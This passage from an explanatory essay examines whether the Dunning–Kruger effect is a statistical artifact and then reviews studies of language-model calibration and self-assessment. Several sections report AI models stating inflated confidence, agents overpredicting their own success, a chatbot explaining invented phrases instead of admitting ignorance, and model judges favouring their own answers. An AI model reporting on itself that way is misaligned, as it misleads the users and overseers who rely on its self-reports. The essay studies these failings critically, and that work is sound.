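Critics have also simulated the pattern with random numbers. If self-ratings are unrelated to scores (r = 0) and b is still 0.4, the bottom quarter overestimates itself by 1.67 and the top quarter underestimates itself by 0.87. According to McGill University, Patrick McKnight, a psychologist who taught the effect to his students, came to see it as an artifact after repeating simulations by one critic, Edward Nuhfer, in different software.

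But if real people's self-ratings were random, nobody would have any idea how skilled they were. The low scorers would be "unskilled and unaware of it", as in Kruger and Dunning's title. The high scorers would be equally unaware, but their ratings would happen to be closer to the truth because everyone would rate themselves somewhat above average.

Simulations therefore show that the quartile chart can't establish whether low scorers are worse than high scorers at judging themselves. Low scorers may still judge themselves badly. An incompetent surgeon who thinks he is competent is just as dangerous to his patients even if better surgeons are equally bad at judging themselves.

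### Taking luck out of the test

Part of the regression is luck. A student who guesses wrong on a few questions gets a lower score, which makes her more likely to land in the bottom quarter. The same bad luck increases her overestimate, which is her estimate minus her score. McIntosh and Della Sala call this double-dipping because the researcher uses one score both to sort people and to measure their error.

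Researchers can avoid this artifact by sorting people by skill on one set of questions and measuring their self-assessment error on another. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, had 151 students and graduates solve 48 visual puzzles, which measured their skill, and then 90 more, on which they estimated their performance. Less skilled people still tended to overestimate themselves more. Skill on the first set correlated −.57 with how far people overestimated their rank on the second, and −.43 with how far they overestimated their score.

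The pattern would survive tests like this even if people at every skill level judged themselves equally well, though Dunning cites its survival as evidence that it is more than an artifact. Scores on McIntosh and colleagues' two sets of puzzles correlated .75. With that correlation, people in the bottom quarter on one set in the example above would average 0.75 × −1.27, or about −0.95, on the other. Their average self-rating would still be 0.03, so they would overestimate themselves by 0.98 instead of 1.30. Removing luck therefore eliminates about a quarter of their overestimate. The rest remains because self-ratings correlate only weakly with skill, and in this example that is equally true of everyone.

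Economists have another way of dealing with luck, called an instrumental variable. Feld, Sauermann and de Grip (2017), in *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence*, applied it to economics students' predictions of an exam grade. The problem it solves can be written as:

exam grade = skill + luck

overestimate = prediction − skill − luck

Good luck on an exam raises a student's grade and lowers their overestimate, so the two are negatively related even if every student's prediction matches their skill exactly. A student's average grade in other courses also reflects skill, but not luck on this particular exam. Feld and colleagues therefore used only the differences in exam grades that could be predicted from grades in other courses. Less skilled students were still more overconfident, but the relationship was significantly weaker than in the ordinary analysis.

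Dunning says that the effect in this result was somewhat reduced but "survived quite well". He also cites two papers he co-wrote, Kruger and Dunning (2002) and Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in which the pattern remained after corrections for unreliable tests. These results rule out luck as the whole explanation, but people of every skill level could still be equally vague about their own ability.

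### Looking for unequal errors

Gignac and Zajenkowski proposed two tests in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact* (2020). Neither test should find an effect if people at all ability levels judge themselves equally well. *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?* (Hofer, Mraulak and colleagues, 2022) describes both tests.

The first, the Glejser test, examines whether low scorers' self-ratings are harder to predict. The researcher fits a straight line relating self-ratings to scores, measures how far each person is from the line, and checks whether the distances are larger among low scorers. The second examines whether the relationship between self-ratings and scores is curved. If people with more skill also have more insight, self-ratings should hardly rise with scores at the bottom of the range and rise steeply at the top.

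Gignac and Zajenkowski applied both tests to self-rated and measured intelligence in a sample of the general public. The quartile chart showed the usual pattern, but the line relating the two measures was essentially straight, and people's distances from it didn't vary significantly with measured intelligence.

Gignac and Zajenkowski's result depends partly on how they measured self-ratings. The forum post *the dunning kruger of disproving dunning kruger* points out that participants marked one of 25 columns grouped under five labels from "very low" to "very high". Gignac and Zajenkowski spaced the columns evenly along the IQ scale. Hiller (2023) argued in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* that a bell-shaped conversion would probably have been more appropriate. The choice matters because stretching the ends of a scale can change whether a relationship looks straight or curved. *Still no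 Dunning-Kruger effect* reanalyzed the data with Hiller's conversion and again found no evidence for the effect.

Other studies have had similar results. Hofer and colleagues tested 281 people, most of them university students, on verbal, numerical and spatial intelligence. The quartile method indicated a Dunning–Kruger effect for verbal, spatial and overall intelligence, but the newer tests gave some support for it only in verbal intelligence. In *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* (2024), Lebuda, Hofer and colleagues asked groups of 425 and 317 people to think of creative uses for objects such as a brick. The quartile method again showed the effect in every version of the study, but the newer tests didn't show it consistently.

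In most of Lebuda and colleagues' comparisons, people slightly underestimated their creativity on average, yet the lowest quarter still overestimated theirs. Regression to the mean predicts this pattern even when people aren't optimistic overall. General optimism only makes the lowest scorers' error larger than the highest scorers' error.

The newer tests also have weaknesses. The Glejser test doesn't account for the direction of errors, so it can't distinguish low scorers who are overconfident from low scorers who are erratic. And a sample of a few hundred people may be too small to detect a slight curve in the relationship between measured and self-assessed ability.

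### Whether low scorers miss more of their errors

A much larger study did find a bend. In *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) repeated Kruger and Dunning's tests online, with 3,515 people taking the grammar test and 3,543 taking the logic test. They then compared two models of how people estimate their scores.

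In both models, a person estimates her score by combining what she expected beforehand with her impression of how each question went. Since her impressions are unreliable, she should give some weight to her expectations, and this alone makes low scorers guess too high. Her unreliability is measured by e, the chance that she misjudges whether an answer is right, so an e of 0.5 means her judgments are no better than chance.

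chance of thinking an answer is right = (1 − e) × chance it is right + e × chance it is wrong

In the first model, e is the same for everyone, while in the second it falls as scores rise, as the dual-burden account predicts. The second model fitted better on both tests, by far more than chance would explain. In its best-fitting version for the grammar test, e fell from 0.45 for someone with no right answers to 0.35 for someone with a perfect score. For the logic test, it fell from 0.50 to 0.35.

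Dunning cites this study as support for the original explanation. McIntosh and Della Sala reply that the difference between the models is tiny. Jansen and colleagues' own figures support this, since letting e vary reduced the squared error of the model's predictions by only 1.0% on the grammar test and 1.6% on the logic test. When they plotted the results by quarters, as Kruger and Dunning had, the two models looked the same. Nearly all of the pattern in the famous chart would therefore appear even if low and high scorers were equally good at spotting their errors.

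The small difference could still be real, and its size would explain why smaller studies tend to miss it. In Jansen and colleagues' planning simulations, even samples of 4,000 people favoured the second model only 82% to 85% of the time. But Jansen and colleagues inferred e from overall estimates and never asked people which answers they thought were right. Anything else that flattens the line among low scorers, such as some of them answering carelessly and then guessing their score at random, would look the same. They excluded people who failed an attention check or finished in under five minutes, which reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

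McIntosh and colleagues had participants rate how certain they were of their answer to each of 90 puzzles, on a four-point scale. People who solved fewer puzzles were also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The correlation between the two abilities was .66, so in this sense Kruger and Dunning were right.

However, someone who guesses at most puzzles has little information on which to base her certainty ratings. McIntosh and colleagues therefore also calculated how well each person's ratings used the information they had for solving the puzzles. This measure was almost unrelated to skill (−.13, with a confidence interval from −.29 to .05). The weaker solvers were also less certain overall, as they should have been.

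McIntosh and colleagues then estimated how much low scores and poor self-monitoring each contributed to overestimation, and attributed almost all of it to low scores. This is partly true by definition, because overestimation is the estimate minus the score, so a lower score makes it larger. But the result fits their argument that the pattern needs no further cause. Although low scorers did miss more of their errors, this explained very little of their greater overestimation, at least on these puzzles.

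Results may differ on other tasks. In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect*, Coutinho, O'Sullivan and Abuelenien (2026) had 383 students judge each of their answers on a 20-question English test. The low scorers were highly confident in both their right and wrong answers, which Coutinho and colleagues take as support for the dual-burden account.

The difference may depend on whether the task has a tempting wrong method. Dunning gives the example of £100 earning 5% interest a year for 20 years. With compound interest it grows to £265, but many people add £5 a year, get £200 and feel sure of their answer. People with no method are more likely to realise that they don't know. In a study by Williams, Dunning and Kruger, the effect was strongest among people who followed a consistent but mistaken rule. The card puzzles at Cornell also have a tempting wrong method.

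McIntosh and Della Sala agree that a wrong rule can cause real overconfidence. This is probably the strongest example for the dual-burden account, because someone who checks her answer with the same wrong rule will find it correct. Someone stumped by a visual puzzle, by contrast, has a reason to doubt her answer.

### Sorting people by confidence

Dawson and de Meza (2026), in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, reverse the original claim, arguing that able people are the most overconfident. They reanalysed data from a large repetition of Kruger and Dunning's experiments, starting from the idea of sorting people by their expected score instead of their actual score. People can't foresee their luck, so sorting by expected score doesn't group the unlucky together.

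On its own, this would replace one artifact with another. In the earlier example, the quarter with the highest self-ratings would rate themselves at 1.67 on average and score 0.37, overestimating themselves by 1.30. The quarter with the lowest self-ratings would rate themselves at −0.87 and score −0.37, underestimating themselves by 0.50. These are the same errors as before, but now the most confident people seem to be the worst judges.

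Dawson and de Meza therefore treated both scores and expectations as partly random. They found that people with high expectations performed better and were more overconfident. According to the University of Bath's summary, overconfidence is universal but strongest among the most capable.

One proposed explanation for overconfidence among able people is that it signals their skill. A peacock's tail is a sign of health because only a healthy bird can survive while dragging it around. Similarly, extreme confidence is more dangerous for a novice driver than for an expert, so it can be a believable sign of skill. This theory would explain why able people are overconfident, but statistical evidence is needed to show that they are.

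The statistics depend on how much of the variation in people's expectations is random. On Jansen and colleagues' grammar test, estimated scores had a standard deviation of 3.91 and actual scores 3.40. If chance made up the same share of the variation in both, and without it expectations would put people in the same order as their skill, expectations would rise by 3.91 ÷ 3.40, or about 1.15 points, for every point of skill. The most skilled people would then overestimate themselves most.

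If many people have settled but mistaken beliefs about their grammar, those beliefs aren't random noise, and removing them would remove the errors that the study is about. If the correlation between underlying expectations and skill is below about .87, expectations rise by less than a point for every point of skill, and the least able are again the most overconfident. Asking people for the same estimate on several occasions would help to distinguish settled beliefs from passing guesses, because only the guesses would change from day to day.

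Whichever side is right about the cause, sorting people by confidence suits someone reading a self-report. The reader knows how highly the speaker rates herself and wants to know how good she is. The original chart sorts people by test score, which the reader doesn't have.

### What each side can still claim

Dunning's broadest reply is that the errors are real whatever causes them. In one study he cites, covering more than 1,100 medical students, those who got a D+ or lower in an obstetrics and gynaecology exam had expected a B− on average. In another, 36 of 95 medical students failed a test of resuscitation, and only three of the 36 realised it. Such overconfidence could put patients at risk even if it is a case of regression to the mean.

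The resuscitation study is weaker evidence that failing students judge themselves less accurately than passing ones. If nearly all 95 students assumed that they had passed, the successful ones were right without having judged themselves any better. Stronger evidence came when the students watched a video of their own performance, and 19 of the 36 who had failed still didn't realise it. This suggests that some of them didn't know what good resuscitation looks like, as the dual-burden account predicts.

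Dunning also mentions a survey about vaccines in which the people who wrongly claimed to know as much as doctors about autism also knew the least. McIntosh and Della Sala object that the survey may measure the same thing twice if its knowledge test includes some of the myths these people endorsed.

Defenders of the original account can still claim that low scorers greatly overestimate themselves, that they are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and that people who follow a mistaken rule can fail to notice the errors it causes. But the quartile chart isn't evidence for their explanation, because it would look nearly the same if low and high scorers judged their own performance equally well.

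The evidence supports critics' claim that regression and general optimism account for most of the pattern, and that any extra blindness among low scorers is small on the tests studied so far. This doesn't mean that low scorers know how badly they have done. Nor have critics shown that low scorers are never worse judges of themselves than high scorers. Jansen and colleagues' result suggests that they can be, and the smaller studies could easily have missed a difference of that size.

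Self-ratings and ability are positively correlated, so the student who says "I'm good at geography" is more likely to be good at it than a classmate who says he is hopeless at it. None of this evidence supports the most common use of the effect, which is to treat a person's confidence as a sign of incompetence.

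## Testing whether weaker models misjudge themselves more

If the Dunning–Kruger effect applies to language models, readers should discount a weak model's self-reports more than a strong model's. This matters in practice because companies often give routine work to small, cheap models. Several studies claim to have found the effect in models, but most have a problem known from the research on people. Low scorers can overrate themselves most even when everyone judges themselves equally well.

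### Confidence in single answers

Most of these studies ask a model how likely each of its answers is to be right, then check its calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches the share of answers it gets right. In a made-up example, two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right.

| Model | Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
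| A | 70% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| B | 95% | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| B | 75% | 40 | 16 | 40% |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find its 30 mistakes. Model B's confidence averages 87% although it is right only 70% of the time, yet someone who checks only the answers it gave with 75% confidence will find 24 of its 30 mistakes. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) uses a similar example to show that the less useful model can get the better calibration score.

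The usual calibration score, expected calibration error, averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over all answers. It is zero for A and 17 points for B (0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 35). Another score, AUROC, measures how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is .50 for A, no better than chance, and .79 for B.

AUROC partly reflects skill, since people who are guessing have little to base their confidence on. Psychologists therefore use a measure called meta-d′. It builds on d′, which measures how well a person tells two possibilities apart, such as whether a faint tone was present or absent. Meta-d′ is the d′ that would produce the person's confidence ratings if she had used all her information to make them. If her d′ is 2 and her meta-d′ is 1, her ratings are less informative than they could have been.

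Dunning objects to this kind of adjustment. In an interview for Nautilus' *Why We Think We Know More Than We Do* (2026), he discusses a study that separated skill from self-judgment and found that high performers were no better than weak performers at judging themselves. He points out that they had been better before the separation, and that nobody separates the two in real life. He is right when a user is deciding which answers to check, and AUROC is the measure to use for that. The adjusted measure is useful for finding out why weak performers miss their mistakes.

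Meta-d′ also doesn't work for open questions such as "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?", because the model isn't choosing between two possibilities. Cacioli instead calculated how much of the uncertainty about whether an answer was right disappeared once the model's confidence was known. He measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its own words, rather than a number it stated. Early versions of the study reported that ranking four small models by accuracy gave the exact reverse of ranking them by how informative their confidence was. But the marking program had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, because it overlooked right answers inside longer sentences. With better marking, the rank correlation between accuracy and informativeness was −.80 on one set of questions and zero on the other. Four models are too few to establish either figure, and the correction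 shows how easily marking errors can create this kind of pattern.

### The hard–easy effect

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. Dunning's explanation in the interview is that people always pick the best answer they can find, so their confidence stays moderate to high while their accuracy depends on how hard the question is.

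In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in 11 models. Overall, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the law school admission test, but most were underconfident on science trivia and reading questions.

Those tests differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval, a test in which only difficulty changes. The prompt gives a person's sex and current age, and the model guesses their age at death. The model then gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability comes from American life tables. The models' average confidence was 34.2% for the 1-year range, where the real probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where the real probability was 92.0%.

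Between those two ranges, the real probability rose by 82 points and confidence by only 46. A straight line through the two results gives, in percentage points:

stated confidence = 29 + 0.56 × real probability

overconfidence = 29 − 0.44 × real probability

Suppose two models both follow this line on some test. One gets 30% of the questions right and is overconfident by 16 points, while the other gets 80% right and is underconfident by 6. A chart of the two would look like the Dunning–Kruger effect, even though both models judge themselves in the same way and the test is just harder for the weaker one.

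Constant confidence produces an even stronger pattern. In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, Ghosh and Panday (2026) tested four models in 24,000 trials. According to the trade publication ActuIA, Kimi K2 was right 23.3% of the time with a calibration error of .726, while Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 75.4% of the time with an error of .122. If both models had stated 95% confidence on every question, their errors would have been about .72 and .20, which would reproduce most of the difference between them.

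Kimi K2's score may also be too low. The blog Vibe Agent Making reports that the model got only 3.9% of questions right on a trivia test, which is surprisingly low for such a large model. If the marking missed correct answers, as it did in Cacioli's early versions, some of the apparent overconfidence isn't real.

LifeEval contains some evidence that weaker models are worse at judging themselves. The table shows five of the 11 models. In the last column, 0 means confidence adjusted fully to difficulty and 1 means it didn't adjust at all.

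| Model | Score (best possible 56.8%) | Average confidence | Rise in overconfidence with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | .09 |
| GPT-o3 | 54.2% | 54.1% | .19 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | .60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5% | 72.0% | .87 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 1.00 |

All five models guessed ages about equally well, so low scores can't explain why Llama and Haiku were so overconfident. Of all 11 models, five were reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Their confidence correlated .94 with the real probability, compared with .48 for the other six.

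This result may have little to do with self-knowledge, however. Guessing an age at death requires knowing how long people typically live, and stating the right confidence in that guess requires knowing how much lifespans vary. Anyone with a life table could work out both. The weaker models seem to have lacked a statistical skill, and the test can't show whether they would also fail to notice their own mistakes in geography or Python.

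### Six models and 37 programming languages

*The Confidence-Competence Gap in Large Language Models* (2023), an early search for a Dunning–Kruger effect, found parallels with human overconfidence but no solid evidence of the effect. The best-known claim to have found it comes from a Microsoft Research paper, *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025), which tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages and measured their confidence in two ways. For absolute confidence, a model rated each answer from 0 to 1. For relative confidence, it saw two questions and chose which it was more confident of answering. The researchers converted these choices into scores using methods that rank chess players by their wins and losses.

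The weaker models, such as Mistral and Phi-3, overestimated their performance, while GPT-4o's confidence was closer to its results. Models were also more overconfident in rare languages such as COBOL and Prolog than in Python or JavaScript. Luck in the scores can't explain much of this, because the smallest set had 90 questions and most had 1,000. But the hard–easy effect predicts both findings, because rare languages are harder and every language is harder for a weak model.

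A model's average relative confidence also depends very little on how good the model is, because when it says which of two questions it feels surer about, one question gains what the other loses. The researchers then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, which puts the average near the middle for most models. On this scale, a model that gets 30% of questions right will tend to look overconfident, and one that gets 90% right will tend to look underconfident. The paper notes that its strongest models seemed underconfident by this measure, but the scale would probably have produced that result anyway.

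The paper's main correlations don't measure the effect either. It defines overestimation as absolute confidence minus relative confidence, so actual performance isn't part of the calculation. This difference has a correlation of +.775 with performance, so it is larger where models do *better*. The paper concludes that absolute confidence becomes less reliable as performance improves, yet elsewhere it treats the same correlations as measures of the strength of the Dunning–Kruger effect. It also reports identical figures for the 37 languages and the six models, including a p-value of about 0.00000002. Six models can't produce a p-value that small with a correlation of that size, so one set of figures is probably a copy of the other.

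The researchers leave open whether the pattern is purely statistical. Their charts show that models can be badly overconfident about rare programming languages, but not that weaker models have less insight into their own errors.

### Models compared with people

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with human participants on yes-or-no reasoning questions. An algorithm generated the questions, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. People were right 66% of the time and thought they were right 70% of the time. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about as accurate as people but far more confident. Because accuracy was similar, the difficulty of the questions can't explain the difference in confidence.

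Average overconfidence ranged from about 20 points for GPT o1 to about 60 for GPT-3.5, but all five models stated similar confidence. The ranking by overconfidence was therefore nearly the reverse of the ranking by accuracy, as would be expected if confidence were the same for every model.

GPT-3.5's result is still odd. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence of 60 points means it was right at most 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random between two answers. It may have made the same mistake repeatedly or favoured one of the answers. The nearest human equivalent is perhaps Dunning's example of people who calculate interest by the wrong rule and feel sure of the result.

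Sun and colleagues base their claim of a Dunning–Kruger effect on how steeply accuracy fell as confidence fell. When people and the better models said they were 100% sure, both were wrong roughly one time in five or six. But when GPT-4o's or GPT o1's confidence fell by 10 points, its accuracy fell by about 25 points, compared with about 5 for people. A model that is right 83% of the time when it reports 100% confidence would be right only 58% of the time when it reports 90%, so its overconfidence would grow from 17 points to 32. The researchers suggest that a model can't detect what is missing from its training data, whereas a person may realise that she knows little about Roman history.

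That may be true, but the gap between confidence and accuracy can widen without it. The gap grows whenever accuracy falls faster than confidence, which will happen if a model gives only high confidence ratings. Suppose its stated confidence is 100% when it has strong evidence and 88% when it has almost none. Its ratings distinguish the two cases well, but 88% is far too high for the second. A reader who knows this can treat a rating of 90% as a warning that the model may have little evidence.

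The analysis also sorts answers by confidence rather than models by skill, so it doesn't test whether the least able models misjudge themselves most. Accuracy fell more steeply in the more advanced models, which Sun and colleagues describe as a stronger Dunning–Kruger effect. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) describes the same study as finding an "inverted" Dunning–Kruger pattern.

Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which people did have another advantage over models. People and four models predicted how well they would do at tasks such as trivia and a drawing game like Pictionary, and both groups tended to be overconfident. When they estimated afterwards how well they had done, only the people seemed able to adjust.

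### Strong models that overrate themselves

*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, the study of model judges mentioned earlier, found the opposite of a Dunning–Kruger effect. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and gave their reasoning. Each then compared its own answers with those of the other models. The researchers kept only pairs with one right and one wrong answer, and dropped any verdict that changed when they swapped the order of the answers. The strongest model, DeepSeek-V3, preferred its own answers more often than they were correct, while the weaker models preferred their own less often than those answers were correct.

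Random errors would have pushed the results the other way. Suppose that every model picks the better answer 80% of the time, whoever wrote it. Then:

claimed win rate = 0.8 × real win rate + 0.2 × (1 − real win rate)

A pull towards the middle would lead a model that wins 66% of the time, as DeepSeek-V3 did, to claim about 60%, and one that wins 34% to claim about 40%. DeepSeek-V3 claimed 73%, so something else must have outweighed this pull. One possible cause is a bias towards its own answers. Where its own answer was wrong, DeepSeek-V3 judged less accurately than the two Llama 4 models, although it was more accurate overall than the smaller of them.

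Dunning reports something similar in people. He says experts are better than novices at telling their right decisions from their wrong ones, but are even more confident than novices when they are wrong. Nothing shows that the cause is the same.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite of the win-rate study in *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*. Five models explained how risky different kinds of business are for payment companies, then scored their own and each other's explanations out of 10. A group of 26 payment experts scored the same explanations without knowing which model had written each one.

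| Model | Experts' score | Own score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 8.88 | 9.08 | +0.20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.81 | 8.80 | −0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.20 | 9.34 | +1.14 |
| Grok 4 | 8.05 | 9.08 | +1.03 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 7.73 | 8.52 | +0.79 |

The two models that the experts rated highest were the most realistic about themselves, and they scored their own work below the average that the other models gave it. This resembles a Dunning–Kruger effect, but the models' self-scores all lie between 8.5 and 9.4 and have little relation to the experts' scores. If every model had given itself a 9, the best ones would have looked just as realistic. The lowest-rated model also overrated itself less than the two models ranked just above it, which a simple Dunning–Kruger effect wouldn't predict.

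The two studies used different models and asked different questions. A model choosing between two answers can favor its own, whereas asking it to score a text out of 10 encourages generous scores. Each study tested five models, too few to establish a general rule about strong and weak models.

Surveys of more models also don't show a general tendency for weaker models to misjudge themselves more. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Several models with reasonable accuracy had worse confidence scores than a simple baseline. Barkan and colleagues found that newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting which tasks they would complete, although Claude models improved.

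When Nautilus asked Dunning for a striking example of the effect today, he raised the question of whether chatbots experience it and answered, "Oh, yeah." With some exceptions, he says, they don't know when to hold back. He gives the example of people who invented a phrase and asked a chatbot what it meant. The chatbot explained the phrase instead of admitting that it didn't know. This is good evidence of overconfidence. It would be evidence of a Dunning–Kruger effect in the sense of the 1999 paper only if weaker chatbots explained invented phrases more often than stronger ones, and did so because they lacked the knowledge needed to recognize that the phrases were invented.

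### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers can ask a model the same question 20 times without it remembering the earlier attempts. They can also test earlier versions of the model, because developers save copies during training, called checkpoints, and the early ones know less than the later ones. Researchers can't do either with a person, who may remember the question and can't return to how she was before she learned grammar. An experiment could use checkpoints to test whether weaker models misjudge themselves more.

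1. Take eight checkpoints of one model and give each the same post-training, so that they differ in skill but have learned to talk about confidence from the same examples.
2. Collect 6,000 questions with clear right answers, and divide them at random into two halves.
3. Have each checkpoint answer every question 20 times, each time in a new conversation and with a stated confidence.
4. Rank the checkpoints by their accuracy on the first half of the questions, and use only the second half to measure how well they judge themselves.
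5. In the second half, use ten of the runs to estimate how likely each checkpoint is to get each question right, and sort the questions into groups by that likelihood.
6. Use the other ten runs to compare confidence with accuracy in each group.

Steps 2 to 4 reduce the effect of luck on scores. Chance can easily move a score by 16 points on a ten-question quiz, but it typically moves a score by about one point on 3,000 questions, so hardly any checkpoint would rank low just because it was unlucky. Keeping the two halves separate removes the remaining effect. Step 5 does the same for individual questions, since the other runs will show how difficult a question really is even if a checkpoint got it right by luck in the first ten.

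Step 6 controls for the hard–easy effect by comparing weak and strong checkpoints on questions that are equally hard *for them*. These invented results are for questions that each checkpoint gets right 60% of the time.

| Explanation | Weak checkpoint's confidence | Strong checkpoint's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty produces the whole pattern | 75% | 75% |
| The weak checkpoint is a worse judge of itself | 90% | 65% |

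If both checkpoints state 75% confidence on these questions, they might also state 75% on every other question, and then their confidence would not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The researchers should therefore also compare the checkpoints' AUROC on sets of questions with the same mix of difficulty. The dual-burden account predicts a lower AUROC for the weak checkpoint even with difficulty matched.

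None of the studies described above used this design, but some used parts of it. LifeEval controls difficulty exactly. Cacioli lowered each model's accuracy by raising its temperature, but in three of the four models confidence remained almost as informative. This suggests that worse performance needn't bring worse self-monitoring. However, a higher temperature adds random errors rather than ignorance, and the Dunning–Kruger effect is about ignorance.

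Researchers could also use checkpoints to run a better version of Kruger and Dunning's lesson on card puzzles. They could train one copy of a weak checkpoint on grammar and another on chemistry, then ask both to grade the original checkpoint's grammar answers. If the dual-burden account is right, the copy trained on grammar should find more of the mistakes. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* suggests a similar test, in which researchers vary the training and see whether performance and self-assessment improve together.

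### Better predictors of failure than stated confidence

People deciding which of a model's answers to check may do better to ask the model about something other than its confidence. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 kinds of task. After each task, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, along with six other things, including how much effort the task took, how able the model was at such tasks and how pleasant the task was.

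Ratings of effort and ability generally predicted failure at least as well as confidence did. Each model's best single rating beat confidence by an average of 7 to 10 AUROC points, depending on model type and task difficulty. These figures are somewhat inflated because the best rating was picked after seeing the results. Effort worked best on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence worked best on factual recall tasks. Ratings of pleasantness and other feelings added little. Averaging all seven ratings predicted failure worse than confidence alone, so a user can't get the benefit just by asking more questions.

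Bhattacharyya and colleagues don't claim that models introspect about effort. The length of a long, winding answer is available both to the model that just wrote it and to anyone who reads it, which may be one reason why effort is informative.

Outside evidence can also predict success better than a model's stated confidence when the model works as an agent, taking many steps towards a goal. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested agents on household tasks in a text-based simulation. When the agents had no special training, their stated confidence distinguished successful from failed attempts at the same task with an AUROC of about .65. The number of steps the agent had taken gave an AUROC of .68 in one set of results and .75 in the other. An agent that is still searching for an object after 30 steps will probably not find it. Stated confidence was better at predicting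 which tasks were likely to succeed (.74 and .88) than which attempts at the same task would fail.

Agents are also badly overconfident after they finish. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Gemini predicted a 77% success rate when the real rate was 22%. Agents tended to be best calibrated when asked to look for bugs in the work, though they remained overconfident. The psychologist Dunning similarly recommends that people stop before an important decision and ask why it might be wrong. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense found in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) that presenting a model's answer as the user's own also reduces overconfidence.

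Asking a model for a confidence figure is easy, but seeing one may make the user more overconfident. In a second experiment by Sun and colleagues, people answered a question, saw a model's answer and could then revise their own. This made them more accurate but also more overconfident. Seeing the model's stated confidence as well increased their overconfidence further, without significantly improving their accuracy any more.

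### Abilities shown without a self-report

A model might use information about its own limits that it doesn't state accurately. Researchers who study animals face a similar problem, because a monkey can't say how sure it is. They let the animal skip trials and check whether it skips the ones it would have got wrong. Ackerman (2025) adapted this method for 17 language models in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*.

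In the Delegate Game, a model tries to get as many right answers as possible for its team, either by answering each question itself or by passing it to a teammate. It is first shown how well the teammate did on similar questions. Ackerman had already tested the model alone on the same questions, so he could check whether it passed the ones it had got wrong. A model might also pass questions that look hard to anybody, so he controlled for features such as topic, length and human ratings of difficulty. For some models, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer, which serves much the same purpose as a generic-subject question.

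Many models chose which questions to pass on better than these cues could explain, but the effect was small. The correlation between getting a question right alone and choosing to answer it never rose above about .3. Where Ackerman could see the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers, their spread predicted its choices better, with a correlation of almost .5 for the best model. Newer models generally did better.

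They often used the visible cues badly. Several passed on questions with numerical answers, even though they were better than average at them. OpenAI's models were usually too reluctant to pass, which suggests that the reluctance came from post-training. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet used its teammate well enough for the team to beat either one alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 points on two of the question sets.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answers. Ackerman showed the model a question from the earlier test, told it that its previous answer was wrong without showing that answer, and asked for a different one. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it. Because small changes in wording can alter an answer anyway, he also ran a version in which he told the model only that its answer had been lost.

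Many models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, but even the best did so only about half as often as they should have. Some may have succeeded without predicting their own answers, for instance by choosing more erratically. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini showed a pattern on both sets of multiple-choice questions that no such alternative could explain. These three were not the most successful models in the Delegate Game, so knowing whether one can answer a question seems to be a separate ability from knowing what one would answer.

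The results fit the idea that stronger models know their limits somewhat better, but they aren't enough to support the Dunning–Kruger claims, because even the strongest models made little use of that knowledge. The method offers another way to check the chatbot's claim that it is strong at Python. A user could let the chatbot hand programming tasks to a second model, separately have the chatbot attempt every task itself, and count how often it handed over the ones it failed.

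## Reading reports of inner states and of reasons for acting

A user can count how often a chatbot hands over the programming tasks it would have failed, but can't use such a count to check its claim that it used a dictionary because lookups are faster, or that it found the problem interesting. The chatbot could have written the same program for another reason and without any interest. To test such reports, researchers have to change the supposed cause or the inner state and see whether the report changes too.

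### Reasons for choices people didn't make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After six of the choices, participants explained why they had picked the photograph they were now holding. In three of those six cases, the experimenter had secretly used a card trick to hand them the one they had not chosen.

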